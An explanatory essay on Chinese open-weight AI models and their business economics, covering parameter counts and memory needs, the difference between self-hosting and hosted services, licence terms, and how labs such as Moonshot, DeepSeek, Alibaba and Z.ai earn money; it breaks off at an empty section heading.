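# Chinese Open-Weight Models and the Business of Selling AI: Software You Run or a Service You Rent

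## Open weights, and the difference between software and a service

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer publishes as a file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). The leading US developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. The best of these closed models usually make up the frontier, the most capable models publicly available at a given date. Chinese open-weight models have come close to the frontier, usually at lower prices, and a growing number of investors, journalists and engineers argue that the US companies will therefore lose their power to set prices, or even their business.

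The split by country is loose. Meta, a US company, popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight model families alongside their closed flagships. Alibaba has sometimes offered its most advanced Qwen model only to its own cloud customers, according to the newsletter Interconnected.

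### Weights, tokens and active parameters

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and their final values encode most of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly small program to do the arithmetic has the working model.

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the weights. That is why sellers charge by the token and quote prices per million, with a higher price for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends.

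In the simplest design, called dense, every parameter helps produce every token. Many large recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which much of the network is divided into small sub-networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is an extreme case. According to its model card, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, and it selects 16 experts per token. Together with the parts of the network that always run, these make up 104 billion active parameters, under 4% of the total.

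The total count decides how much memory a model needs, by a simple rule:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly train models at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding the finished weights to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, shrinks the file but reduces the model's accuracy somewhat. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits, 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The RTX 5090, the gaming graphics card in the forecast that opens Osman's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), has 32 GB of memory, so the 16-bit version does not fit. The 4-bit version takes up less than half the card's memory, which leaves room for the working memory the model also needs. That working memory grows with the length of the text the model is handling.

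At 4 bits, Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes (TB), or 1,400 GB, so the weights alone would need 44 such gaming cards. Moonshot released the model at 4 bits and trained it in the later stages to tolerate that rounding, so a buyer cannot expect to halve the size again with little loss of quality. The actual download is 1.56 TB according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. It is larger because the format stores scaling factors along with the rounded numbers, and developers usually leave a few sensitive parts at higher precision. K3 belongs in a server rack, on a data-centre machine such as Dell's XE9780, which uses NVIDIA's B300 chips and which Dell lists as compatible.

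The same rule can quickly check hardware advertising. In *Small Is Beautiful* (2026) on DSHR's Blog, the engineer David Rosenthal cites a claim that laptops with NVIDIA's RTX Spark chip, which has 128 GB of memory, can run a model of 120 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs 60 GB, so the claim is plausible. He also cites a desktop tower, on sale for about $94,000, that runs trillion-parameter models. Those need about 500 GB, and K3 needs nearly three times as much.

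The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token requires. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and the 27-billion-parameter dense model uses 27 billion, so K3 does roughly four times the arithmetic but occupies about a hundred times the memory. This is poor value for a single user, because nearly all of the expensive memory sits idle at any moment. A company that answers thousands of requests at once uses much more of that memory, because different requests call on different experts and one copy of the weights serves everybody. So although anyone can download the largest open-weight models, they are economical mainly for operators with many users.

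A small model here is one that fits on a single consumer device, with up to a few tens of billions of active parameters. The cutoff is a convention. *Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford-led study that Rosenthal quotes at length, sets it at 20 billion active parameters, which includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B even though its weights take up about 60 GB at 4 bits.

### What an open-weight release leaves out

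"Open weight" and "open source" mean different things, although the press often uses them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, lists four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a system. Ramakrishnan explains in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026) that for an AI model, meeting this standard requires releasing the training code and enough information about the data for outsiders to meaningfully reproduce the result. The developers of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Llama release the weights but disclose relatively little about how they made the models. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* places such releases midway between closed models and fully open ones. Few commercially significant models are fully open. Ramakrishnan names OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and BLOOM as coming closer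 to full openness, and notes that NVIDIA published Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026 with its training data and recipe.

James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, says open weights let people run a model privately, but they still cannot see what went into it or why it behaves as it does. He called this "open distribution" in comments to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

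Published weights can still come with conditions. Moonshot describes K3 as open-weight rather than open source. Its licence requires any business that sells models as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the combined revenue of the business and its affiliates exceeds $20 million over twelve consecutive months. Companies that use the model internally owe nothing.

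These omissions matter a lot to scientists and security reviewers, but less to a buyer who wants a cheaper supplier. The published file is enough for that buyer to hold the weights, adapt them and move them from one set of machines to another. But the model can't improve the way the Linux operating system did, year after year, through small corrections that people sent in. As Ramakrishnan points out, nobody can send in a small correction to a weight file. A better base model takes another training run, which few organisations can afford. Users can fine-tune the model they have by training it further on their own data, but they have to wait for the developer to release the next generation.

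### Four ways to use a model

The oldest arrangement is the developer's API (application programming interface), through which a customer's program sends a request to the developer's servers and receives the answer. Chat subscriptions work the same way, except that the customer uses a web page or an app. Any company that runs a model on its own servers and charges for each use is an API provider.

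A second company can download an open-weight model's weights, run them and sell the answers, which gives the customer a hosted open model. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already selling the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. Willison found that most of these providers charged exactly what Moonshot did. NVIDIA also offers a trial of K3 on its own site, under its own terms of service.

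With self-hosting, an organization such as a bank or law firm runs the model itself, on servers it owns or rents from a cloud company, instead of buying answers from a seller. A local model runs on the user's own phone, laptop or desktop computer. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* mentions small Qwen models that run on an iPhone. Combining local and cloud models is also common. The search company Perplexity has a system for Apple computers in which cloud models handle research and reasoning while a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model works with the user's private files on the machine. Deciding which model handles each request is called routing.

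| | Developer's API | Hosted open model | Self-hosting | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Service | Service | Software | Software |
| Who supplies the hardware | Developer or its cloud partner | The host | The user, by purchase or rental | The user |
| What the user pays for | Tokens or a subscription | Tokens | Servers and staff | A device and its electricity |
| Who can withdraw the model | Developer | The host, though others may offer it | The user | The user |
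| Who receives the prompts | Developer | The host | The user's own servers | The user's own device |
| What the developer earns | The whole price | Nothing, or a share by agreement | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

AI is sold as software when the user holds a copy of the model and supplies the hardware, which is true only of self-hosting and local use. A company that buys access to Kimi K3 from a US host is in much the same position as one that buys access to Claude from Anthropic, since both send requests to someone else's computers and are billed for tokens.

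The difference between software and a service affects how to read much of the evidence about open models. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly token use, and stressed that users could download all five and run them on their own systems. But OpenRouter is a marketplace for hosted models, so its ranking records customers moving from one service to another and leaves out use by companies that run a model themselves.

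Much open-weight use takes the form of a service for ordinary reasons. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, observe that most users do not want to self-host because they would have to look after chips, security, monitoring and maintenance. IEEE ComSoc's *Cheap Chinese AI Models* (2026) adds that an organisation running its own model is responsible for integrating it, keeping it safe and replacing it in time.

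### What changes hands

With conventional software, an extra copy costs the maker almost nothing, and extra use costs it nothing, as when the owner of a word processor writes a longer letter. Copying an AI model's weights takes only a download, but each answer takes chip time and electricity wherever the model runs. The main economic difference between software and a service is who pays for that chip time and electricity. A service provider pays and recovers the expense through the token price. The owner of a local model pays directly, mostly in advance by buying the machine.

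When a server is paid for in advance, the cost of each answer depends on how busy the server is. A server that works half the day produces ten times as many tokens as one that works a twentieth of the day, so its fixed cost per token is ten times lower. Providers can keep their chips busy by pooling customers with different habits in different time zones, which a single office cannot do. But a provider's price also has to cover its profit, research and other overheads, which a self-hoster does not pay. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

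Open weights also limit what a service can charge. When only one company has the weights, it can charge whatever customers will pay. Once the weights are public, anyone can rent chips and offer the model for less, so the price cannot stay far above the cost of renting the chips. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, makes this observation in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) about R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025. The K3 licence weakens the effect, because large hosts must now come to terms with Moonshot before they compete with it. The uniform prices on OpenRouter are what one would expect if hosts were paying Moonshot a share, but they don't prove it, because K3 may simply be expensive to run.

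A company that runs a model itself also has much more control over whether it can keep using it. Three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 online in June 2026, a US export order required it to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not separate them from its other customers, Ramakrishnan reports, so the model was offline for everyone until 1 July. Every business built on it lost access without warning. Such an order cannot switch off a copy already on a company's own server. That copy is also unaffected when a provider retires an old version, rewrites its usage policy or raises its price. Ramakrishnan, who runs an AI insurance business and says it stands to gain from wider AI use of either kind, calls this a right to exit, and thinks its practical value depends on how many engineer-weeks it would take to move a working system to another model.

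Customers of a hosted open model have part of this protection, since they can look for another host if theirs drops K3. The licence matters here too. Peter Harrell, a former US official, has argued that downloading weights might legally count as an exempt transfer of information, which would make it hard for Washington to forbid. But a contract between a US host and Moonshot is a transaction, and Interconnected points out that sanctions or import rules would apply to it much more clearly.

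Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using that version, but has no guarantee of getting later ones. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital describes AI capability as an upgrade cycle, in which products built on Chinese models would keep working but fall behind if Chinese labs stopped publishing. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models but have not reached a final policy.

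When customers use a developer's API, the developer receives their prompts. If they use another company's host, that host receives the prompts instead. Shao and Graylin note that choosing a US host for a Chinese model keeps the traffic in the United States. If customers run the model locally, the text need not leave their machine. Landay warns in Scientific American that outsiders don't know exactly what is in the weights, and that some models might "phone home" with users' data. Weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection on their own, so the danger lies mainly in the software around the model and in any tools that users allow it to operate.

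AI as software is weakest as a source of income for the developer. Unlike a closed lab, which is paid for every token, a lab that gives away its weights earns nothing from self-hosted or local copies unless the licence requires payment. Interconnected notes that open-weight labs have so far earned mainly from their own APIs, while other companies captured some of the revenue from hosting. Moonshot accepts this partly because it has no choice. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little notice, and three days after the K3 launch it had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argues that publishing the weights lets Moonshot spread the model using other companies' chips while it continues to sell its API and subscriptions.

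Larger companies can give away model weights and earn money from related products. Alibaba releases Qwen's weights for free and charges for running the models on Alibaba Cloud. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* to show that releasing weights and selling a service are compatible. NVIDIA gives away models and sells the chips to run them. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) sees China following a similar strategy at the national level, giving away weights and selling the infrastructure around them. A Stanford HAI issue brief found various commercial strategies emerging among Chinese open-weight developers, but called their long-term viability uncertain.

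### The argument in five steps

The case that open-weight models will undo the sellers of AI services usually arrives in fragments. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Chinese labs favour models that are efficient, specialised and able to run on the user's own hardware.
2. Such models do much of the work as well as frontier models.
3. Running them costs less overall than paying an API provider.
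4. Customers will therefore switch.
5. Enough revenue will leave with them to remove the API providers' advantage.

The conclusion is that selling AI as a metered service will stop being the lucrative business its investors expect.

The Stanford HAI brief describes Chinese labs as giving priority to computationally efficient models suited to flexible deployment, but it does not call them specialised. The idea of specialisation comes from people describing the whole industry. About a dozen AI insiders who spoke to Fortune (2025) at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon foresaw small operations built on agents that do niche tasks and do not need giant models. The most common claim is that most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model. Axios reports this and quotes an unnamed investor who expects open-source models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries, with the remaining 5%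 perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. IEEE ComSoc cites reports that Chinese models are 60% to 90% cheaper than leading US ones and "good enough" for a large share of business use.

Ramakrishnan comes closest to the distinction between software and a service, asking whether intelligence will be a service that companies rent from a few suppliers or an input that they possess and adapt. In *AI is just software* (2026), Albergotti argues that large language models are very expensive pieces of software, and that Silicon Valley has usually made its money on what people build with software while the software itself was free. Werd I/O, a technology blog, describes open release as a way for Chinese firms to commoditize the layer where US companies earn their money.

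Rosenthal gives the fullest version of this argument on DSHR's Blog. He cites companies' limits on AI spending, the narrowing performance gap, the price difference and the benefits of keeping data and control in-house. He expects the vast majority of requests to run locally, with the big data centres left for training and for models that almost nobody can afford.

Several steps in this argument are weaker than they look. The opening premise combines three properties that need not occur together. Kimi K3 is efficient in the arithmetic it does per token, but it is a general-purpose model and too large to run on a desktop computer. The argument also needs the same Chinese models to rival the frontier and run locally. If the ones that rival the frontier are enormous and the ones that run on a laptop are much weaker, no single model meets both requirements. Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times*,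 whom Rosenthal quotes, separates the two threats for this reason. Small models on local machines could reduce the need for data centres. Big open-weight models use data centres as heavily as closed models do, so they threaten OpenAI and Anthropic but not obviously the companies that own the data centres.

The term "API provider" is similarly ambiguous, because the companies that host Kimi and DeepSeek are also API providers. When a customer leaves Anthropic for a hosted open model, Anthropic loses business to another seller of tokens, but the customer is still buying a service. Even customers who host a model themselves often pay Amazon or Microsoft monthly for rented servers.

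The argument also moves from work to revenue, but the investor's 95% is a share of queries, and queries vary enormously in price. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every hundred queries are routine and bring in one cent each, while the other five are long, difficult jobs that bring in 50 cents each. The routine queries then bring in 95 cents and the difficult ones $2.50, so losing all the routine queries would cost the provider a little over a quarter of its revenue. If the difficult jobs brought in only five cents each, the same loss would take away almost 80%. The strength of the last premise therefore depends on how much a difficult query brings in relative to a routine one, which a count of queries doesn't show.

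The conclusion also has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that open-weight competition will lower margins on routine work. Ramakrishnan holds roughly this view. In his most likely scenario, closed labs keep the frontier and remain valuable, but open models become the default for stable, high-volume tasks, so the labs no longer earn money from every use of AI. Taboga expects open weights to redistribute AI companies' profits, not eliminate them, because customers usually buy a service that includes the model as one part. Albergotti thinks the frontier labs will do fine.

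The strong form of the argument is that the business fails. In the *Financial Times* article *Open source could pop the AI bubble*, the president of the Mozilla Foundation argues only that investors have priced in lasting monopoly profits for a few companies, and that valuations will plummet if investors decide most applications do not need closed models. A company can keep operating after its valuation falls. Rosenthal argues for the strong form by adding that the AI companies have debt-like obligations. Using another writer's tally of contracts for computing capacity, Rosenthal puts their payments at $852 billion over 2027 and 2028, due whether or not they use the capacity, against revenue of about $100 billion. On those figures, revenue has to grow more than fourfold in a year. A company with flexible costs can survive thinner margins by shrinking, but one that has promised to pay for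 data centres it no longer needs may not survive the same loss of business. The strong conclusion therefore depends as much on how the US labs have financed their growth as on anything the Chinese labs have released.

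## Whether Chinese labs favour small, specialised models

Chinese labs publish many efficient, specialised models that run on the user's own hardware, and the argument begins with the claim that they favour such models. But the Chinese models that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic are general-purpose and need data-centre machines. The 2026 flagships of Moonshot and Alibaba are several times the size of their 2025 ones.

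### The case for the premise

Much of the evidence comes from *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford HAI issue brief in which Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues profiled four model families: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The largest models in all four are mixtures of experts. Qwen3's largest general model, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. Meinhardt and colleagues link this choice to US export controls, which have limited the advanced chips Chinese labs can buy since October 2022. The design needs less computation, which helps a lot when a lab has few chips.

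They also found that labs, especially the big technology companies, were adding variants for particular uses. Qwen3 comes in eight sizes, starting at 0.6 billion parameters, with versions tuned for maths, coding and ranking search results. Models of around one billion parameters can run on a phone. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to imitate R1's reasoning.

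Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as pursuing efficiency and adoption as goals in their own right, while US companies race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. One of its examples is quantisation, which Alibaba and Moonshot have used to cut the memory their models need, and which might let models run on personal devices. Quantisation alone is not always enough for that, since Kimi K3 is a 1.56 TB download even at 4 bits.

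Developers like the small models. Hugging Face, the main website where people publish and download open-weight models, reviewed a year of Chinese releases in *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). It found that models of 0.5 to 30 billion parameters were the easiest to run locally, adapt and build into business systems. The Qwen model with the most adapted versions published by other people has only half a billion parameters. Chinese labs have also released models that each handle one kind of media, such as Tencent's for video and 3D objects and StepFun's for speech. DeepSeek-OCR, released in October 2025, does little except turn images of pages into text.

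This is good evidence that small, narrow Chinese models are plentiful and popular, but weaker evidence of what the labs favour. Anyone with a single graphics card can adapt a half-billion-parameter model, so students and hobbyists produce many derivatives, and the number of derivatives doesn't show where a lab spends its computing power. Meinhardt and colleagues also report a pattern that fits poorly with the idea that scarcity pushes labs towards small models. If it did, the labs with the fewest chips would publish the most small models. Instead, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each concentrated on a single flagship, while Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, had the resources for a family of models in many sizes.

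### The flagships are getting bigger

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Kimi K3 followed a year later with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, so the arithmetic needed for each token more than tripled, growing slightly faster than total size. Alibaba's largest general Qwen3 model had 235 billion parameters in April 2025, and the Qwen 3.8 model it previewed in July 2026 had 2.4 trillion, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026).

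In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters, which is probably K3's 2.8 trillion rounded up.

The table below compares releases from 2025 with those from 2026. The memory figures are based on the rule from the previous section at 4 bits per parameter and cover only the weights.

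| Model | Lab | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Memory | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT | 336 GB | Server |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 2025 | 30 billion | 3 billion | Apache 2.0 | 15 GB | Gaming graphics card |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 | 118 GB | Workstation or small server |
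| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Jul 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | 500 GB | Server |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | Jul 2025 | 106 billion | 12 billion | MIT | 53 GB | Computer with 128 GB of memory |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | Jul 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT | 178 GB | Server |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 2026 | 27 billion | 27 billion | Apache 2.0 | 13.5 GB | Gaming graphics card |
| Qwen 3.8 flagship | Alibaba | Previewed Jul 2026 | 2.4 trillion | – | Alibaba's own | 1,200 GB | Data-centre server |
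| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot's own | 1,400 GB | Data-centre server |

Two entries for Qwen 3.8 are inferences. Alibaba usually puts the number of active parameters in the name of a mixture-of-experts model, as in "A3B", so the name Qwen3.8-27B, which has no such number, suggests that the model uses all its parameters for every token. The licence in the flagship's row is for Qwen3.8-Max, which is presumably the model Alibaba previewed in July.

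The growth makes sense if efficiency means getting more out of a limited number of chips. A lab can use the savings to offer the same model at a lower price or to train a bigger one for the same money, and Moonshot and Alibaba have often done the latter. Some lab leaders' ambitions also point towards bigger models. Brookings argues that Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones do, but it names as exceptions the leaders of China's two best-known open-weight labs, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu.

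Local government policy has also encouraged size. Under the national "AI+" plan of 2025, the city of Beijing set targets of three to five advanced base models and 100 industry models by the end of 2025, and said it would encourage base models that were open-source and "high-parameter". Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* quotes the targets in translation. (Interconnects is a different newsletter from Interconnected, cited earlier.)

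### Efficient, small, specialised and open

The four words describe overlapping groups of models. Nearly all the Chinese flagships are efficient in that they use a small share of their parameters at a time, from about 9% in GLM-4.5 to under 4% in Kimi K3, but they are still large.

Few Chinese flagship models are specialised. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Kimi K2 as strongest in coding and tool use and R1 as strongest in step-by-step reasoning, but both are general models whose training emphasised those skills. Moonshot increased its emphasis on coding and tool use with K3.1 Pro, whose scores rose far more on tasks that require repeated use of those skills than on exam-style questions. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro also does well at financial analysis, 3D design and security work, so a customer who wants it for one narrow task would still have to host all three trillion parameters.

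Chinese labs do make small, specialised models, such as DeepSeek-OCR and small Qwen models tuned for code, and some businesses need nothing more. But the alarm about Chinese models comes mostly from large, general-purpose ones like K3, which persuade investors that the US labs have lost their lead.

The small models also depend on the large ones. Hugging Face describes leading Chinese companies using models of 100 to 700 billion parameters as "teachers" and distilling their abilities into smaller models. A lab doesn't have to publish the teacher to do this, so it could close its flagships and still give away small models. But if it stopped training flagships, its small models would fall behind too, unless it used someone else's model as the teacher.

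US companies publish small open-weight models too. Brookings mentions Google's Gemma family and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both scaled-down relatives of closed models. So if small models on people's own machines eventually take work away from API providers, Google and OpenAI will have supplied some of those models. NVIDIA publishes its Nemotron models, and in July 2026 the US company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a large model with 975 billion parameters, under an Apache 2.0 licence. Several Chinese labs differ from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in publishing their largest and best models.

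### Why the labs publish their weights

When a lab lets other companies run its model, it gives up revenue only from customers it could have served itself, and Chinese labs often lacked the capacity to serve them. *Part II* of an early 2026 series on Chinese labs in the newsletter AI Proem cites people in the industry who said that demand for answers exceeded the chips available to produce them. Labs were slowing their intake of new users to keep the service stable, and some used the same chips for customers' requests by day and training at night. The newsletter considers API sales limited more by supply than by demand. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions after the K3 launch is an obvious example. Moonshot loses nothing when a customer it has to turn away goes to another host, and that customer may come back for the next model.

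This motive should weaken if a lab gets more chips, because it could then serve the customers it now turns away.

Weak demand at home is a more durable reason. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, write that Chinese companies are unwilling to pay much for services and often build software themselves. They put China's software market at about a quarter the size of the $237 billion US market. Jun Xu, an investor they quote, says the most anyone will pay for AI depends on the cost of the office labour it saves, and Chinese salaries are lower. AI Proem also cites competition. ByteDance and Alibaba gave away office software good enough to make paid rivals pointless, and ByteDance now lets people use its Doubao chatbot free, so a small lab trying to sell AI to Chinese consumers is competing with free products.

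The labs therefore need customers abroad, where few people know them and some distrust them. Open weights help because foreign developers can try a model without signing up for anything, and a company that would never send its data to a server in China can run the model on its own computers. Chloe Fang, who founded a company that generates images and video, told Ngai and Leung that Chinese firms use open source to attract users worldwide and "then release better closed-source models later on". If this also holds for language models, releasing open models is a temporary stage in a company's growth.

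People who spoke to AI Proem said Z.ai hoped to sell to governments that don't want to rely entirely on the United States for AI, such as some in the Middle East. They said the company believed 20% to 30% of the market would be open to Chinese suppliers.

Publishing weights helps Alibaba sell its cloud services. Singapore's national AI programme built its main language model on Qwen3, and Meinhardt and colleagues expect such decisions to bring cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. Researchers at the labs also favour publishing weights because they want standing among their peers abroad, and many believe open work speeds up the whole field.

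State policy has also played a part, though its importance is disputed. The Chinese government has endorsed open-source AI since its 2017 national AI plan, and presents it abroad as a generous alternative to US export controls. In a joint November 2026 report, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party call open-weight release a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite a Chinese cabinet order to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with ties that are hard to break.

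Meinhardt and colleagues are more cautious. They found that the state had mostly supported open-weight AI indirectly, through education, research funding and computing infrastructure, though some local governments also offered money. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and the country's premier invited Liang to a high-level meeting only after its V3 model had attracted attention. This evidence suggests that the state has adopted a strategy that companies had already chosen for commercial reasons. In September 2026 an assistant commerce minister told a press conference that people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times (Yangcheng Pai 羊城派, 2026).

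### How five labs earn money

Alibaba is in the easiest position because it is China's leading cloud provider. It markets Qwen to companies as an "AI operating system" and names HP and AstraZeneca as customers.

Of the five labs, Z.ai is the most interesting case for whether AI can be sold as software. Its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan (about $100 million). According to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), 74% of that came from installing models on customers' own systems and 26% from its cloud API. AI Proem describes Z.ai's domestic business as large accounts, many of them government projects. So a lab can make money from self-hosting, even though the weights are free, by selling installation and support to customers such as government departments.

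But that business is shrinking as a share of the total. The API's share had been under 16% the year before. In the first quarter of 2026 Z.ai raised its API prices by 83%, and use still rose by 400%. Its cloud service reached annualised revenue of 1.7 billion yuan, more than double what the whole company had earned in 2025. Annualised figures extrapolate from a good month or quarter and can mislead, but the Chinese lab with the strongest record of selling AI as software is clearly growing mainly by selling it as a service.

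DeepSeek, like Z.ai, runs its models for paying customers and has worked with public bodies that want their own copies. According to one count from March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies were using its models. On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek published new weights for its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host and sell the model. That day it also raised its API price for output at peak hours from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens.

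DeepSeek raised its price even though competitors can offer the same model. Huxiu's explanation draws on leaked notes from an investor meeting, where Liang said that DeepSeek set prices to recover its costs in ten months and that outside hosts could not match its costs. If Liang is right, DeepSeek gives away the weights but keeps the engineering that makes them cheap to run. Huxiu reasonably cautions that a higher price from DeepSeek gives outside hosts more room to compete. Charging more at busy times also suggests that DeepSeek is short of chips.

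Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, and since releasing K3 it has tried to collect a share of what other hosts earn. Hong Kong-listed Chinasoft International disclosed a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot in July 2026. DigitalOcean, a US cloud company, confirmed to Reuters that it pays Moonshot for help running the model efficiently and for early access to the next one. Reuters also reported that in late August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and was asking for up to 30% of their K3 revenue.

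DeepSeek may have a similar arrangement. AI Proem reports industry gossip that DeepSeek gives Tencent's cloud business its weights and designs before release, for payments on the order of a billion yuan. This would fit the DigitalOcean deal, since early access to weights that will soon be free is still worth paying for if a host can use the time to get them running well.

MiniMax runs several consumer apps and a platform for developers, and has experimented more than the others with charging through its licence.

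The House committee says that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and cheap computing. AI Proem's sources thought DeepSeek, at least, was very profitable. Both could be right about different companies, but the sums involved suggest that most of these labs can't yet cover their costs. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) mentions a report that DeepSeek raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026, about 150 times Z.ai's revenue for 2025. Investors and parent companies are paying for much of the training, and a company that builds on free Chinese models depends on that funding continuing.

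### Licences tighten at the top

In 2025 Chinese labs were dropping licence conditions. DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3 in December 2024, but a month later it released R1 under the MIT licence. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that allow almost any use, including resale. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Hugging Face found that Apache 2.0 had become nearly the default for Chinese models.

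Some labs reversed course in 2026, and mainly for their largest models. Huxiu compared the new terms:

| Model | Date | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | April 2026 | Every commercial user |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | Commercial users whose product earns over $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Companies that sell access to models, if their total revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months |
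| Qwen3.8-Max | By August 2026 | Companies that sell access to models, or coding and office assistants, if their total revenue exceeds $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | All companies that sell access to models, or coding and office assistants |
| Qwen3.8-27B | By August 2026 | Nobody (Apache 2.0) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | August 2026 | Nobody (MIT) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Nobody (MIT) |

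Moonshot has tightened its licence terms sharply. Kimi K2's licence required only that companies with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue credit the model. K3's licence requires a contract, and its revenue threshold is much lower. The threshold applies to a company's total revenue, so a start-up earning $19 million entirely from hosting K3 needs no contract, while a large cloud company needs one before it can earn anything from the model.

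Alibaba's terms also protect its own products. They define an assistant to include coding and office tools, with Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples, but not things like translation and shopping apps. Alibaba lets others build on its flagship as long as they don't use it to compete with Qoder and QwenWork.

Competition limits how restrictive a lab can make its licence. Developers objected to the licence for MiniMax M2.7, and two months later MiniMax let smaller businesses use M3 commercially if they credited the model and sent a notice. DeepSeek and Z.ai offer strong models under the MIT licence, so a lab whose terms are too strict will lose users to them. MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp faced a similar licensing problem earlier, and all three changed their licences after cloud companies began selling their open-source products as hosted services.

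The new conditions change very little for companies that run a model for their own use. K3's licence exempts internal use, and smaller models such as Qwen3.8-27B remain free for any purpose. The terms affect only the largest hosts. SiliconFlow, the biggest independent seller of tokens in China, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below every threshold in the table. In China the revenue thresholds mostly affect the clouds of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu. The tighter terms therefore matter most for hosted open models, because the charge raises the lowest price at which large hosts can offer them.

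Labs also limit their licences for reasons other than money. MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea. A company representative said the US was excluded because of copyright lawsuits by Hollywood studios.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also have closed models alongside their open-weight ones, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Alibaba has sometimes kept its best Qwen model closed. Qwen3.8-Max falls between that practice and the free release of 2025, because its weights are published under a restrictive licence.

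### What Beijing may restrict

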